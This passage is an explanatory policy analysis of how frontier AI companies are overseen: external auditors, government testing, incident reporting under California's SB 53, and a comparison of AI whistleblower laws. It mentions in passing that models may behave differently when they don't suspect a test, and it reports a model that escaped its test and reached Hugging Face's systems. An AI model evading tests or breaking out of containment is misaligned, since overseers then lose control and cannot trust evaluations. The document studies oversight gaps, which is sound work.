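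The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and according to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do so. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but not whether those procedures would be enough to control a much more capable model, which is a research question.

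Incident reporting gives officials a record of what has already gone wrong. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of Congress have proposed national versions. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make companies disclose their models' dangerous capabilities. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act combined incident reports with independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

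A company with poor monitoring may report few incidents because it notices few. Trial registration lets outsiders spot a missing result because the trial is already on a public list, but they have no such list of incidents to check a company's reports against.

| Check | What it can make visible | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | What a model can do, and whether the company describes it fairly | Models and evidence that the company doesn't share; findings that it asks evaluators not to publish |
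| Government testing | Behaviour that officials can reproduce and vary | How a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Auditors | Whether a company follows its own procedures | Whether the procedures are good enough |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | Failures that nobody noticed or that fall below the reporting threshold |

Most of these checks depend on the goodwill of the companies. Auditors may fear losing a client, as they do in finance, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to test the next model. Suppose an independent auditor would report a serious safety problem 80% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Suppose also that an auditor who depended on the company would suppress half of those reports. Someone who began by thinking that there was a 20% chance of a problem would have these estimates after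 a clean report:

**independent auditor: odds of 1/4 × (0.20 ÷ 0.95) = about 0.05, a probability of about 5%**

**dependent auditor: odds of 1/4 × (0.60 ÷ 0.975) = about 0.15, a probability of about 13%**

A critical report would be equally strong evidence from either auditor. Dependence on the company mainly weakens an auditor's reassuring reports, which are the ones the company is most likely to publicise.

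Someone other than the company can choose its auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the people who measured their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would depend on the government instead of the companies, and an administration determined to win an AI race with China might not welcome bad news either.

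### Which employees does the law protect?

Employees often see problems before any auditor does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting them. United States law protects only some of these reports. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the federal law that protects people who report dangers to the public covers only government employees. Laws for private companies generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. It is unclear, for example, whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee for warning a government agency that a model might escape from its test and reach Hugging Face's systems, as a model later did.

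The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would change this. One reason for the bill, according to Chuck Grassley's office in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Jacob Coxon's resignation then helped prompt separate Senate talks on AI safety, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

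California's SB 53, which applies to AI companies, has whistleblower protections, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, shareholders, and people working for contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
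| For which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including ones that are very likely to happen | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate | The employer, the responsible authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or colleagues who can investigate |
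| Is a danger covered if nobody has broken a law? | Yes, if it is catastrophic | Not by itself | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

California's SB 53 therefore gives some protection to people who forecast danger, but only if the feared harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it has no such minimum and federal courts have interpreted similar wording for decades. Some of them also belong to Gitau's group, and they campaign for the bill, so they have a stake in its success. Readers can, however, compare the texts.

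In the EU, an employee would have to connect the danger to a breach of the law. The AI Act may make this easier, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. An employee who thinks a company has ignored such a risk could report that as a breach. The claim would be much weaker if the employee thought the company had followed every rule and was still likely to cause a disaster.

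None of these laws seems designed for a warning like Coxon's. He trained models, which probably puts him outside California's definition of a covered employee. He posted his warning on X, and the federal bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the public. His prediction that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes a substantial danger, but a court might not consider it specific. An employee who told a regulator that a named model had failed a particular test, and that managers planned to release it anyway, would have a far stronger case, and the regulator could check that report much more easily.

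Gitau and colleagues see other weaknesses in the federal bill. It would require employees to show a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, a requirement new to federal whistleblower law. Employees might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could point to almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, and to cover unvested shares and immigration status, which companies could otherwise use to pressure staff.

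Even a good definition of a protected warning may not help an employee who can't prove why the company fired them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, employees would have to show only that their warning contributed to the company's decision. Gitau and colleagues would go further by having courts presume retaliation if the company acted within 90 days of the warning, unless the company could show otherwise.

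The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher who tests a model usually works for an evaluation organisation and is neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI company, so the bill might not protect a researcher who reported that the company had misrepresented the results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies, had a similar gap. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints failed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary, and Congress extended the law in 2010.
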